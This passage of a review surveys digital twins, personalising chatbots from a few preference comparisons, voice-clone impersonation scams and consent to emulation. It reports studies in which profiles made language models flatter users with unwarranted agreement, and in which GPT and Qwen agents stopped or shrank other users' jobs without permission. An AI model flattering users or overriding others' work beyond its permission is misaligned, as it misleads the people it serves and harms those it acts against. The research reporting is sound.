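Park and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that an interview may show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not whether they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. They cite research in which the chance to improve one's reputation increased generosity more among self-interested people than among those who already cared about others. Two people might therefore both describe themselves as generous and give when others are watching, but only one would give in private. Hypothetical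 questions about dividing money might help to tell them apart, as might interview questions that ask directly about lending, tipping and donating.

### One earlier rating or seven

A tiny amount of personal data can apparently be enough to predict how a smoker will rate health messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages about quitting. They used five-point scales to score each message's content and how much it would help them cope with cravings and quit. Each participant's digital twin, a language model given their background and up to seven of their earlier ratings, then predicted their ratings of the other three messages.

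Accuracy was about the same whether the twins had one earlier rating or seven, but it differed from that of models that had no ratings from the participant. This suggests that one rating is enough.

| Grok-4-Fast's exact accuracy | Background only | Background and earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 37% | 48% |
| Help with cravings | 32% | 44% |
| Help with quitting | 28% | 44% |

Both versions had the same 23 facts about the participant, including age, smoking habits and motivation to quit. The instructions differed somewhat, but the earlier ratings are the most likely reason for the gain of 11 to 16 points. If accuracy is already that high after one rating, most of the gain comes from the first rating.

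It is less clear what the twins learned from that rating. Some people give high marks to almost everything, while others stay near the middle of the scale. A single rating is good evidence of such a habit, but not of which messages the person prefers. Han and colleagues discuss these differences but did not test the obvious baseline of predicting each person's own average or most common rating for every message. If that baseline scored as well as the twins, the twins would have learned only how generously people rate.

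Further ratings may also have helped in ways that the accuracy figures don't show. Each figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so a modest improvement could go undetected. Two other scores, which give more credit for predicting the less common ratings, varied more with the number of earlier ratings. The study therefore supports collecting at least one rating, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from the next six.

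### Past behaviour and self-report

The retest in the economic games is usually used as a ceiling, but it also serves as a prediction from past behaviour. Assuming that participants will repeat what they did two weeks earlier gives an error of 0.21, compared with 0.28 for predictions from the interview, so one earlier choice in the same game was more informative than a two-hour conversation. The smokers' ratings are opinions rather than decisions, but an earlier response to the same kind of question was also more useful for predicting them than a long list of facts about the person.

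These comparisons favour past behaviour because the new decision was so similar to the old one. A model could presumably learn little about how someone shares money from twenty of their chess games. People also make many important decisions, such as whether to emigrate, too rarely to leave a useful record. Broader records may help in some of these cases. In work that Park and colleagues cite, a model predicted people's later behaviour from their everyday computer use.

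An interview can also clarify an ambiguous record. Someone who never donates to charity may be selfish or short of money, and a model given only the donation record can't distinguish between the two. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether that person would start donating after a pay rise.

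## Learning one user's preferences from a few comparisons

A chatbot can learn what a person likes without imitating that person. Personalised alignment means fitting a model's behaviour to the preferences or values of one user instead of users in general. Researchers usually learn these preferences from comparisons, in which the user picks the one they prefer of two responses to the same prompt. Given 3 to 50 comparisons from a real user, recent methods predict that user's other choices one to six percentage points more accurately than a model that treats everyone alike.

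### Why standard training fits an average user

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many people compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained on their choices to score responses, and the chatbot is then trained to give high-scoring ones. The standard reward model has no record of who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues note that this omission amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's.

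In their example of a 51% to 49% split, a standard reward model gives the majority's choice, A, a score only slightly higher than that of the alternative, B:

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49}\approx 0.04$$

The gap between the scores would be just as small if every user were nearly indifferent, so it doesn't show that users are split into two camps with strong, opposite views. Further training then favours A for everyone. A model given each user's camp could satisfy them all. With a 99 to 1 split, that information would help only one user in a hundred, so personalisation helps most where people disagree.

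The average is also always further from a minority's preferences than from the majority's, as *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves. Suppose 80% of users choose a blunt answer nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose it one time in ten. The average rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's.

### Reward factorisation, step by step

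*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PReF. Like the reward model of Barreto and colleagues, it combines features common to everyone with weights specific to each person.

1. Several users judge the same pairs of responses. Their choices form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
2. A standard algebraic technique, singular value decomposition, approximates this table with a few weights per user and a few features per pair.
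3. Training refines the weights, along with a network that computes the features from the text, until together they give the recorded choices a high probability. A penalty on large weights keeps this stable, because doubling every feature and halving every weight would otherwise leave the predictions unchanged.
4. A new user answers one question at a time. The features stay fixed, and after each answer the system refits only that user's weights.
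5. The system asks next about whatever its predictions are least certain of.
6. The final weights steer a language model without retraining it, for example by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest personal score.

For the fifth step, let $\phi$ be the difference between the features of two responses. PReF looks for the pair that maximises

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi},\qquad H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top+\beta I$$

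The sum runs over the questions so far, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user would choose the first response, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two features, brevity and formality, and $\beta$ is 1. The user has answered three questions, each comparing a short response with a long one that was equally formal. If the difference in brevity was 1 each time and the model gave both responses a 50% chance, $H$ is $1+3\times0.25=1.75$ for brevity and 1 for formality. The uncertainty would be $1/\sqrt{1.75}\approx0.76$ for another question about brevity and 1 for a question about formality. PReF would therefore generate a formal and an informal response of similar length for the user to choose between.

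In a test with simulated preferences, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. With fewer than ten answers, PReF predicted preferences 10–15% better than a standard reward model, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking).

The users in these tests were largely artificial. One dataset had 84 simulated users, each with two preferences, such as for short answers, and a language model made their choices. The other started from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. PReF needs several people to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so the researchers used a language model to fill in the missing judgements.

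Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who made 15 comparisons to train the system and 15 to test it. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The trial did not include responses personalised for somebody else, so some of the improvement may have come from changes most people would like, such as cutting padding.

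### How many comparisons other methods need

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasoning instead of fixed features. The model reads a user's earlier choices, describes the user's tastes, writes a weighted list of criteria for the current request and scores each response against it. The evaluation included 131 real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

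| Comparisons from the user | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|
| None (a reward model that treats everyone alike) | 67.2% |
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

With one or two comparisons, personalising the model made its predictions worse than ignoring the user. The same was true of Barreto and colleagues' method with five or fewer. The eight-point jump from two comparisons to three is surprising, because theory predicts that each extra observation will help less than the last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least three choices to judge whether a user is consistent. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so part of the jump could be chance. For other users, accuracy may take more comparisons to level off, because the benchmark's creators had selected data that seemed well suited to personalisation.

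Similar users' choices helped only when combined with the user's own. Combining 16 assessments based on the user's own choices with 8 based on similar users' choices raised accuracy to 75.9%. Using similar users' choices alone gave 66.9%, about the same as the model that treated everyone alike.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced meta reward modelling, which trains a model to adapt quickly. For each training user, the method adjusts a shared set of starting weights using a few of that person's comparisons, then tests the result on the rest. Training changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. These weights act much like a Bayesian prior, because a new user's weights move only a short distance from them. Two shared features were enough, and adding more made little difference.

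*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds responses that nobody has rated to the training data. The system first learns from a user's comparisons, then labels unrated responses as ones that user would like or dislike, and also trains on the labels it is confident about. Comparisons show only which of two responses is better, so scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The researchers correct for this by pushing the average score of each pair towards zero. Training on the extra responses made predictions for the training users 3 to 6.5 points less accurate without this correction, and 0.5 to 1.8 points more accurate with it.

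The next table gives results for users who were not in the training data. The non-personal models were trained on the same kind of comparisons, but without information about who made them. "Reddit" refers to a dataset in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post.

| Method and dataset | Comparisons from each new user | Test users | Non-personal model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
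| P-GenRM, PRISM | 3 | Real | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Meta reward modelling, PRISM | Those in about 3 conversations | Real | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Meta reward modelling, Reddit | 50 | Real | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PerSPL, Reddit | 50 | Real | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| PerSPL, Chatbot Arena | 12 | Real | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| PerSPL, PersonalLLM | 9 | Simulated | 89.0% | 95.5% |

When Xu and colleagues ran both personalised methods on Reddit, PerSPL beat meta reward modelling by only 0.3 points. PerSPL's gain over a non-personal model looks about three times as large as that of meta reward modelling, mostly because Xu and colleagues' non-personal model scored 3.5 points lower than Cai and colleagues'.

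Xu and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from each new user in only one test. Increasing it from 10 to 50 raised accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 66.0%. These users were also simulated, and each one's preferences were a weighted mixture of human ratings for qualities such as correctness and length.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives every user the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 items. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and proposes 20 features, such as humour or level of detail, and a smaller model scores every response on each feature. The system then learns only 20 weights per user. With 50 answers, it picked the user's preferred explanation out of four 75% of the time, and its accuracy was similar with only 16. GPT-4o simulated all 18 users, ten as fantasy characters and eight from profiles of people with different tastes in explanations.

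### Unusual users

A method can do well on average and still fail people with uncommon tastes. Meta reward modelling gives extra weight in training to users whose choices it predicts badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure doesn't prove that the model misunderstood those people, because each participant had only about three conversations for testing and some would score badly by chance. Even if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. Researchers would need many more comparisons from the same people to distinguish unusual users from unlucky ones.

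Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users into 50 groups by taste to check whether predictions were less accurate for people with less common tastes. Average accuracy was about 65% whether they weighted every group or every choice equally, so predictions were not generally worse for small groups. Accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, and a group's average would not reveal poor predictions for a person unlike anyone else.

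Thonet and colleagues' most unusual user was Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian who seldom liked any of the actions he was offered. An automated judge rated even the options he chose at 2.9 out of 5 for fit, compared with an average of 3.5 across the characters. Actions generated from his learned weights scored 3.3. If Grog always picks the most aggressive of three mild actions, a model can learn that he values aggression and suggest a more aggressive one. But GPT-4o invented Grog and made his choices, so a real person with unusual tastes might be less consistent and harder to learn.

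PerSPL has no special treatment for unusual users. Its self-generated labels could even make its results worse for them, because a model that has inferred someone's preferences incorrectly would then train on its own mistakes.

### What the scores leave out

Choosing between two chatbot replies reveals something about a person's tastes but much less about their values. Someone may pick the friendlier reply and still want to be told when they are wrong. As with digital twins built from surveys, the data help most with questions similar to those the person has already answered, so fifty choices between summaries of Reddit posts are unlikely to show how someone would weigh honesty against loyalty.

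How researchers ask people to compare replies also affects which replies they prefer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at replies to moral claims that a language model had judged to be wrong. In Chatbot Arena, participants favored the reply that agreed more with the user, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, participants favored the reply that agreed less, by 2 points. The two datasets also had different participants and conversations, so the wording of the task may not explain the whole gap.

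Preferences also vary with the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. A single set of weights would average the two. P-GenRM can write different criteria for different requests, but a user's three earlier choices may all come from one kind of situation.

Most of these datasets contain few comparisons per person and do not measure how often people make the same choice when asked again, so we can't tell how close 70% accuracy is to the best achievable in practice.

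### The case for personalised alignment

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that hundreds of millions of people with different values, political beliefs and expectations of conversation use language models. A small number of developers and researchers usually decide how the models should behave, which can exclude some groups. *Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that standard training serves an average user who may not exist.

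Personal preferences matter even more when a model acts for someone instead of just talking to them. An agent booking a holiday has to weigh price against comfort many times, and asking the client about every choice would save them little effort. If it follows the average traveller's preferences, it may choose hotels that are too expensive for one client and too uncomfortable for another.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for handling the same disagreement with social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. It describes ordinary RLHF as an opaque or flawed way of combining people's preferences. Personalisation works for a chatbot's tone of voice, but the rule on whether it helps to build a weapon has to be the same for all users, because the consequences fall on other people.

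### Flattery, reinforced beliefs and manipulation

The best-measured risk of personalisation is flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message increased the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the user and the message rather than from the extra text. The users were synthetic and the messages were deliberately provocative, so the rates in everyday use are probably different.

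Comparisons could also teach a model to flatter, though on average people reward flattery only slightly. In three large sets of human comparisons examined by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right. This is reassuring about average users, but a personal reward model learns from one person, and someone who always picks the reply that agrees with them would train it to favor agreement.

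As a remedy, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) recommends adjusting a model's tone and empathy while keeping the facts the same for everyone. But tone can be hard to separate from content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write a scoring guide for supportiveness, and the guide rewarded responses to users that "validate their views". A small model trained to score well on this guide gave unwarranted agreement 6 points more often than one trained on the opposite guide.

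Personalisation may also narrow what people read and believe. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personalised models increase selective exposure, the tendency to see mostly information that fits one's existing views. The *Position* paper favours personalisation but acknowledges this risk, along with the risk of value lock-in. A model fitted to someone's past choices could keep supporting opinions they might otherwise have outgrown.

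Thonet and colleagues warn that a few dozen answers could also help someone manipulate a user, for example to influence a vote or sell a deceptive product. To guard against this, they use features with plain descriptions, so that users can see what the system has learned and switch off anything they dislike. This protects people only if the company running the system is honest, since a manipulator has no reason to let users switch features off.

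### Limits on what users can change

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three levels of control. National or international rules would set limits that nobody could change, companies could add their own restrictions, and users would customise the model within those limits. For example, a law might forbid help with fraud, a company serving schools might block sexual content, and a pupil might ask for simpler explanations. Vidgen told the Oxford Internet Institute that personalised models "feel like an obvious win", but only up to a point.

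Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a narrower limit, withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement. Their results give this some support, since the profile had about half the effect or less when a long conversation separated it from the question. Such tasks are hard to recognise, though, because users seldom say when they might be wrong.

Neither proposal deals with harm that arises when many agents each act reasonably for their own user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in 77 scenarios where people had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared giving each person a separate agent to having a single coordinator serve everyone.

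Teams generally did worse than the coordinator. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget and could message one another, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 4 and 7 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had better total results, so the group gained at the expense of particular users.

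In another set of scenarios, agents arranged a shared food order or trip, and one person had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to act on it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that agents must read their messages before ordering. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of the reruns met the request, compared with 46% without the rule.

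These agents followed explicit instructions rather than preferences learned from comparisons, so the experiments don't show that better knowledge of a user makes the group worse off. It might even help, because an agent that knows what its user cares about least can concede those things. A coordinator could also use a personal reward model for each person it serves, so whose preferences to learn is a separate choice from how many agents should act on them. In the clinic, clearer instructions reversed the result. When every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator without those instructions.

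## Impersonation in practice

An impersonator only has to convince one person for a few minutes, which takes much less data than emulating someone well. Cloned voices have deceived people in real cases, but these cases are poor evidence of how little audio is enough. Most well-documented cases involve public figures with hours of speech online, and nobody outside the scams knows how much of it the impersonators used.

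### Why deception takes less than emulation

A scammer writes the voice clone's words, so the clone only has to sound like the person, not predict what they would say. The call can be short, and a voicemail gives the recipient no chance to ask questions. Listeners in experiments also know they are there to judge voices, whereas someone who thinks a relative is in jail is focused on the emergency.

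Telephone scams worked long before voice cloning was cheap. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues tried ten kinds of fake scam call on 3,000 people at a university, without warning them. One kind, which combined a forged workplace number with a story about the recipient's pay, tricked about 10% of recipients. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), people who had entered Social Security digits said in a follow-up survey that the company's caller ID helped convince them. Most survey respondents who had received a fake tax call already knew that the tax authority doesn't make such calls.

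The number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) explains that once the network where a call starts accepts a false number, later networks accept it without checking. The American caller ID standard, STIR/SHAKEN, still depends on phone companies to vouch for their callers.

A persuasive request can matter as much as the voice. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 American adults each heard or read one scam scenario and rated how likely they were to comply. Across all the AI scams, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36.1% for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress and 32.6% for a human stranger asking for a donation without imitating anyone. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not participants thought the caller was human.

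These percentages probably overstate how many people would pay, because they include the unsure and nobody had money at risk. They could also understate the effect of a cloned voice, since the voice presumably did not belong to the participant's own sister. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that research on scams and research on audio deepfakes have developed largely separately. In its experiment, participants hear human and AI voices read the same scam scripts and judge whether each voice is human, but not whether they would comply.

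A scam can also be profitable even if most attempts fail. The phishing study estimated that calls using three of the six AI systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour, while human callers on American wages would lose $27 an hour. But many scammers don't pay American wages. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), two fraud-prevention companies describe criminal compounds staffed by trafficking victims. The real saving from automation may therefore be smaller.

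### A staged scam call from a familiar voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment much closer to a real scam. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers looked for common themes in how the participants described the experience.

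A familiar voice calling from a trusted number was highly effective at persuading people to do what the caller asked. Participants on both sides of the call thought this would work especially well in a family emergency, such as a grandchild's arrest or a relative's car accident. The only immediate protection they saw was a codeword agreed in advance.

Seven pairs are far too few to estimate how often such a call would succeed. Even if all seven recipients had complied, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend down to 59%. The calls also combined the cloned voice with a trusted number, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Comparing them with calls in a stranger's voice from the same number would help separate the two effects. The study didn't aim to find the smallest amount of audio that works, so although the result is evidence about the danger of a good clone,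 it doesn't show how much of a person's data the clone requires.

### Cases involving public figures

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Paul Carpenter, a magician, received $150 to create the 40-second message with ElevenLabs, whose cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. Carpenter had decades of Biden's speeches to choose from, but the amount he used isn't public. Regulators fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, $1 million. Prosecutors also charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

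In June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. Kumari reports in *AI impersonator pretending to be US Secretary of State Marco Rubio targets* (2025) that the impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department warned every American embassy and consulate in a cable dated July 3, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert*.

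Rubio's speeches and interviews are easy to find. The Decoder estimates that online services generally need 15 to 20 seconds of audio to clone a public figure's voice, but this estimate is not specific to Rubio's impersonator.

Reaching the right people may have been harder than copying the voice. A month earlier, someone had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to legislators and business executives. According to ASIS International, the impersonator had obtained the contacts from Wiles's phone, though the calls came from a different number. The FBI (2025) warned in December that people posing as senior American officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since at least 2023. Some asked for money or copies of personal documents, while others proposed meetings or asked about American policy. Canadian authorities had reported a similar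 campaign in June, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (2025).

The largest loss in these cases was in Singapore in 2026, where a businessman transferred more than S$4.9 million. Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026) describes how scammers invited him by WhatsApp and email to a supposed government meeting about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. They asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement, staged a video meeting with AI-generated political leaders, and showed him forged documents requesting "emergency funding". The Singapore Police Force confirmed in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) that the meeting used deepfakes.

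Broadcasts of Singapore's leaders would have given the scammers plenty of material, but how much they used is unknown. Other parts of the scam also greatly helped the deepfakes deceive the victim. The victim had already received an official-looking invitation, and a promise of secrecy would have discouraged them from checking the story with someone else.

A cloned voice can fool even people who know the real one. In another 2026 case, two Russian pranksters used an AI clone of the Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov's voice to deceive an adviser who knew it. Recordings of Umerov were also plentiful, since he had given many public speeches and interviews. RazomUA's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* calls this the first publicly confirmed case of its kind. That seems doubtful, because *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* describes an energy company that lost €220,000 in 2019 after scammers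 imitated a chief executive's voice.

The smallest amount of audio linked to a specific case is 15 seconds, but that figure is a guess. Jay Shooster, an American lawyer, said that scammers called his father using a clone of Shooster's voice and nearly obtained $30,000 for fake bail. Shooster suspects that they used a 15-second clip from a television appearance, according to The Decoder's *Scammers use 15-second clip to create AI voice clone*. That fits the laboratory evidence that a few seconds can be enough, but he can't know which recording they used, or whether a frightened parent would have noticed a poor imitation.

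### What the fraud figures count

Official statistics can't show how much money people lose to cloned voices, because most agencies classify fraud by the story the criminal tells, not by the technology used.

| Body and category | Losses in 2025 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints that mention AI | $893 million | Text, images, video and voices |
| FBI, AI-linked business email compromise | over $30 million | AI-written emails and cloned voices |
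| FBI, distress scams | over $5 million | Imitations of relatives or friends in trouble |
| FTC, impostor scams | $3.5 billion | Any impersonation, with or without AI |
| UK Finance, police or bank impersonation | £55.5 million | Any method |
| UK Finance, CEO fraud | £5.6 million | Any method, though usually email |

The FBI's report for 2025 is its first with a separate section on AI. According to SecureWorld's article *FBI* (2026), investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in reported AI-related losses, while distress scams, the closest category to scams that use cloned family voices, account for less than 1%. But the FBI counts AI only when victims recognise and report it, so the most convincing voice clones are the least likely to appear in the figures.

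The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, divides losses to impostors by whom the criminal claimed to be, with nearly $1 billion going to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake government agencies. Many victims also never report the fraud. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that all fraud in 2024 could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses.

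Reported American losses to impostors have nearly tripled since 2020, but British losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. British cases of CEO fraud fell from 461 to 197 over the same period. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation. Cheap voice cloning therefore hasn't increased successful impersonation everywhere, although the British figures might have fallen further without it.

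### Impersonation in writing

Written impersonation costs companies far more than the known cases of voice cloning, but there is much less evidence that it depends on imitating anyone's style. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier, cost victims who reported it to the FBI $3.05 billion in 2025. Only about 1% of those losses had a confirmed link to AI. SecureWorld notes that chatbots can reproduce an executive's tone and vocabulary, but it doesn't report how much of that person's writing criminals supply or whether the imitation makes victims more likely to pay.

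Victims often trust a message because of the account it appears to come from. In the CEO fraud that UK Finance describes, criminals either break into the company's email system or make a message appear to come from the chief executive. An employee who sees the right name and address has little reason to analyse the prose, and a two-line payment request is too short to analyse anyway. Most prompted imitations fail authorship verification, as noted earlier, but this offers little protection unless someone runs the software on a longer text.

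A long private exchange would be harder to fake, since the victim could ask about shared memories and might notice unfamiliar phrasing. The friends in Guo and colleagues' study did well at spotting imitations, but they were looking for them, unlike the recipient of an ordinary message.

### Call-backs and family passwords

The simplest defence is to hang up and call the person on a number that the recipient already had. Forging the number shown on an incoming call does not normally redirect calls made to the real number, so SecureWorld's warning that calling back a "known" number is no longer reliable seems too pessimistic. Calling back fails if the scammer supplied the number or controls the real person's phone, and it is less useful when the recipient has no independent number for the supposed caller, as with a senior official. Singapore runs a 24-hour helpline for people who are unsure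 whether they are dealing with a scam.

A cloning system can't learn a family password from the sound of someone's voice. An hour of recordings is no more useful for getting past the password than five seconds, unless someone says it in them. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends asking relatives on the phone for a password. One participant interviewed for *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, said their family had adopted code words after older adults they knew received fake emergency calls.

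The evidence for passwords is still mostly people's belief that they would work. Shooster had warned his family about cloned voices, and they almost paid anyway, so a relative in a panic might also forget to ask for the password. A fairly simple test would be to repeat the staged calls with half the pairs using a password.

### Detectors and watermarks

Barrington and colleagues point out that most detectors analyse recordings after the event and don't work during a live call. Monitoring everyone's calls would also raise privacy problems.

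Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because most calls are genuine. The detector in Müller and Choong's study classified 94.5% of clips correctly. If a phone company ran a detector that was equally accurate on real and cloned voices on 100,000 calls, ten of them clones, it would catch about nine clones but also flag about 5,500 genuine calls. People would soon ignore the warnings. A detector may be more useful for checking a few high-value payments, where a false alarm causes only a short delay.

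A watermark is a hidden signal that a cloning service adds to its audio for software to detect later. It could help investigators trace a clip to the service that made it, but the absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a recording is real, because impersonators can use systems that don't add one and phone lines may degrade the signal. *RVCBench* tested 18 open-source cloning models, which gives some idea of how hard it would be to get every developer to add watermarks.

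### Voice as a bank password

Some banks use a customer's voice to confirm their identity. Voice cloning weakens this check because a voice is not a secret, and customers can't change it after a leak the way they can change a password. Saygili and colleagues' five-second clones would usually pass speaker verification, though a bank's system may add other checks.

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in 2024, it recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts, but SecureWorld suggests that companies give voice verification renewed attention, along with confirmation through a separate channel. Using a voice match as one signal among several is easier to justify than letting it authorise a payment alone.

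Dropping voice checks would also create a problem for some blind people, who find it hard or impossible to use the usual alternative of a face scan or a photograph of a document. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* worried that voice verification, the method accessible to them, might also be the most vulnerable to AI. Banks that withdraw it would need a replacement that doesn't depend on sight, such as a physical security key or a code the customer can hear.

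## Consent to being emulated

Consent normally protects people by letting them withhold something. This works poorly for voices, because anyone who has posted a holiday video has probably already supplied the few seconds of speech a cloning system needs. The system is otherwise built from other people's speech, and removing one speaker from a training set of thousands would not make that speaker harder to clone. Emulating a person's opinions and decisions depends more on that person's own data, so refusing to supply them still gives some protection.

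### What a refusal takes away

Prose falls between voice and opinion in how easily a person can prevent emulation by withholding data. The imitations that expert readers favored came from models fine-tuned on authors' complete works. A private person could keep that much writing off the internet, but the people they write to would still have copies, and an employer may have years of their emails.

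With survey answers, refusing to supply your own data limits a model's ability to emulate you far more than refusing to help train it. Someone who had declined both the interview and the survey in Park and colleagues' study would have left the model with only their demographics, which predict answers barely better than always choosing the most common one. Declining to be one of the other people in the training data would have changed almost nothing, since increasing the training group from 200 people to 841 improved the conventional classifier by only about 0.004 points per extra person.

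Refusing consent matters most when a model is meant to predict a person's decisions, because a record of their past choices predicts similar new ones better than an interview does. But a bank, a shop or a website usually holds that record, which makes it hard for the person to withhold. The chess site Lichess, for example, publishes its users' games, so a player who wants to keep theirs private has to play elsewhere.

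People can still make predictions about someone who refuses consent entirely. A company can ask a model what women of a certain age, education and party tend to think, and apply the answer to a woman who has told it nothing else. This is closer to stereotyping than to emulation, and rules about consent to emulation can do little to prevent it.

### Collecting, building, using and keeping

Suppose a teacher agrees to record her lessons for pupils who are ill. The school might then clone her voice, use the clone to correct a mistake in one lesson and to teach a new course, and keep it after she leaves. Agreeing to the recordings doesn't mean she agreed to any of this. The school needed her cooperation only for the recordings, so it has no practical reason to ask her again.

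Permission to build a clone is also hard to give in advance, because the result may differ from what the speaker expects. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 non-native speakers of English and cloned their voices with three widely used systems. Listeners who didn't know which clips were clones rated the clones warmer than the original recordings (2.8 against 2.4 on a five-point scale), more authoritative and more like a "customer service voice". They also said they would trust the clones more and feel more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. The clones sounded more like native speakers, and accent-recognition software placed every clone from one system in a group of varieties that includes American, British and Australian English.

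Zhou and colleagues saw the same changes even when they gave the systems longer clips, averaging 37 seconds, instead of single sentences. A speaker who agrees to have their voice copied may therefore get a more persuasive voice with a different accent, and should hear the copy before agreeing to any use of it.

A twin is easy to delete if it consists of a transcript in a prompt, a stored voice embedding, or a copy of a model fine-tuned on one person. A model trained on a thousand people at once has no separate part to delete for each person, and removing one person completely may require retraining the model.

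### Research participants who become twins

The survey answers in Twin-2K-500 are public, and at least three other research groups have since used them to build or test twins. None of those groups needed to contact the participants before asking the twins new questions. A political campaign could likewise ask the twins questions that some participants would have refused to answer.

Interviews can also include information about people who never agreed to take part. Park and colleagues asked participants to tell their life stories and to say whether they, their family or their friends had ever been arrested. A participant can consent to a twin that uses their own arrest, but a brother whose arrest they mention hasn't agreed to its use.

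Asking participants to approve every new study would remove much of the reason for having twins, which is to avoid going back to people. Researchers could instead ask participants at the start which subjects and kinds of client they accept, and set a date when access ends. They would then have to keep the data on their own servers and answer other people's queries, because they can't recall a file that others have downloaded. This would make it harder for outsiders to check their results.

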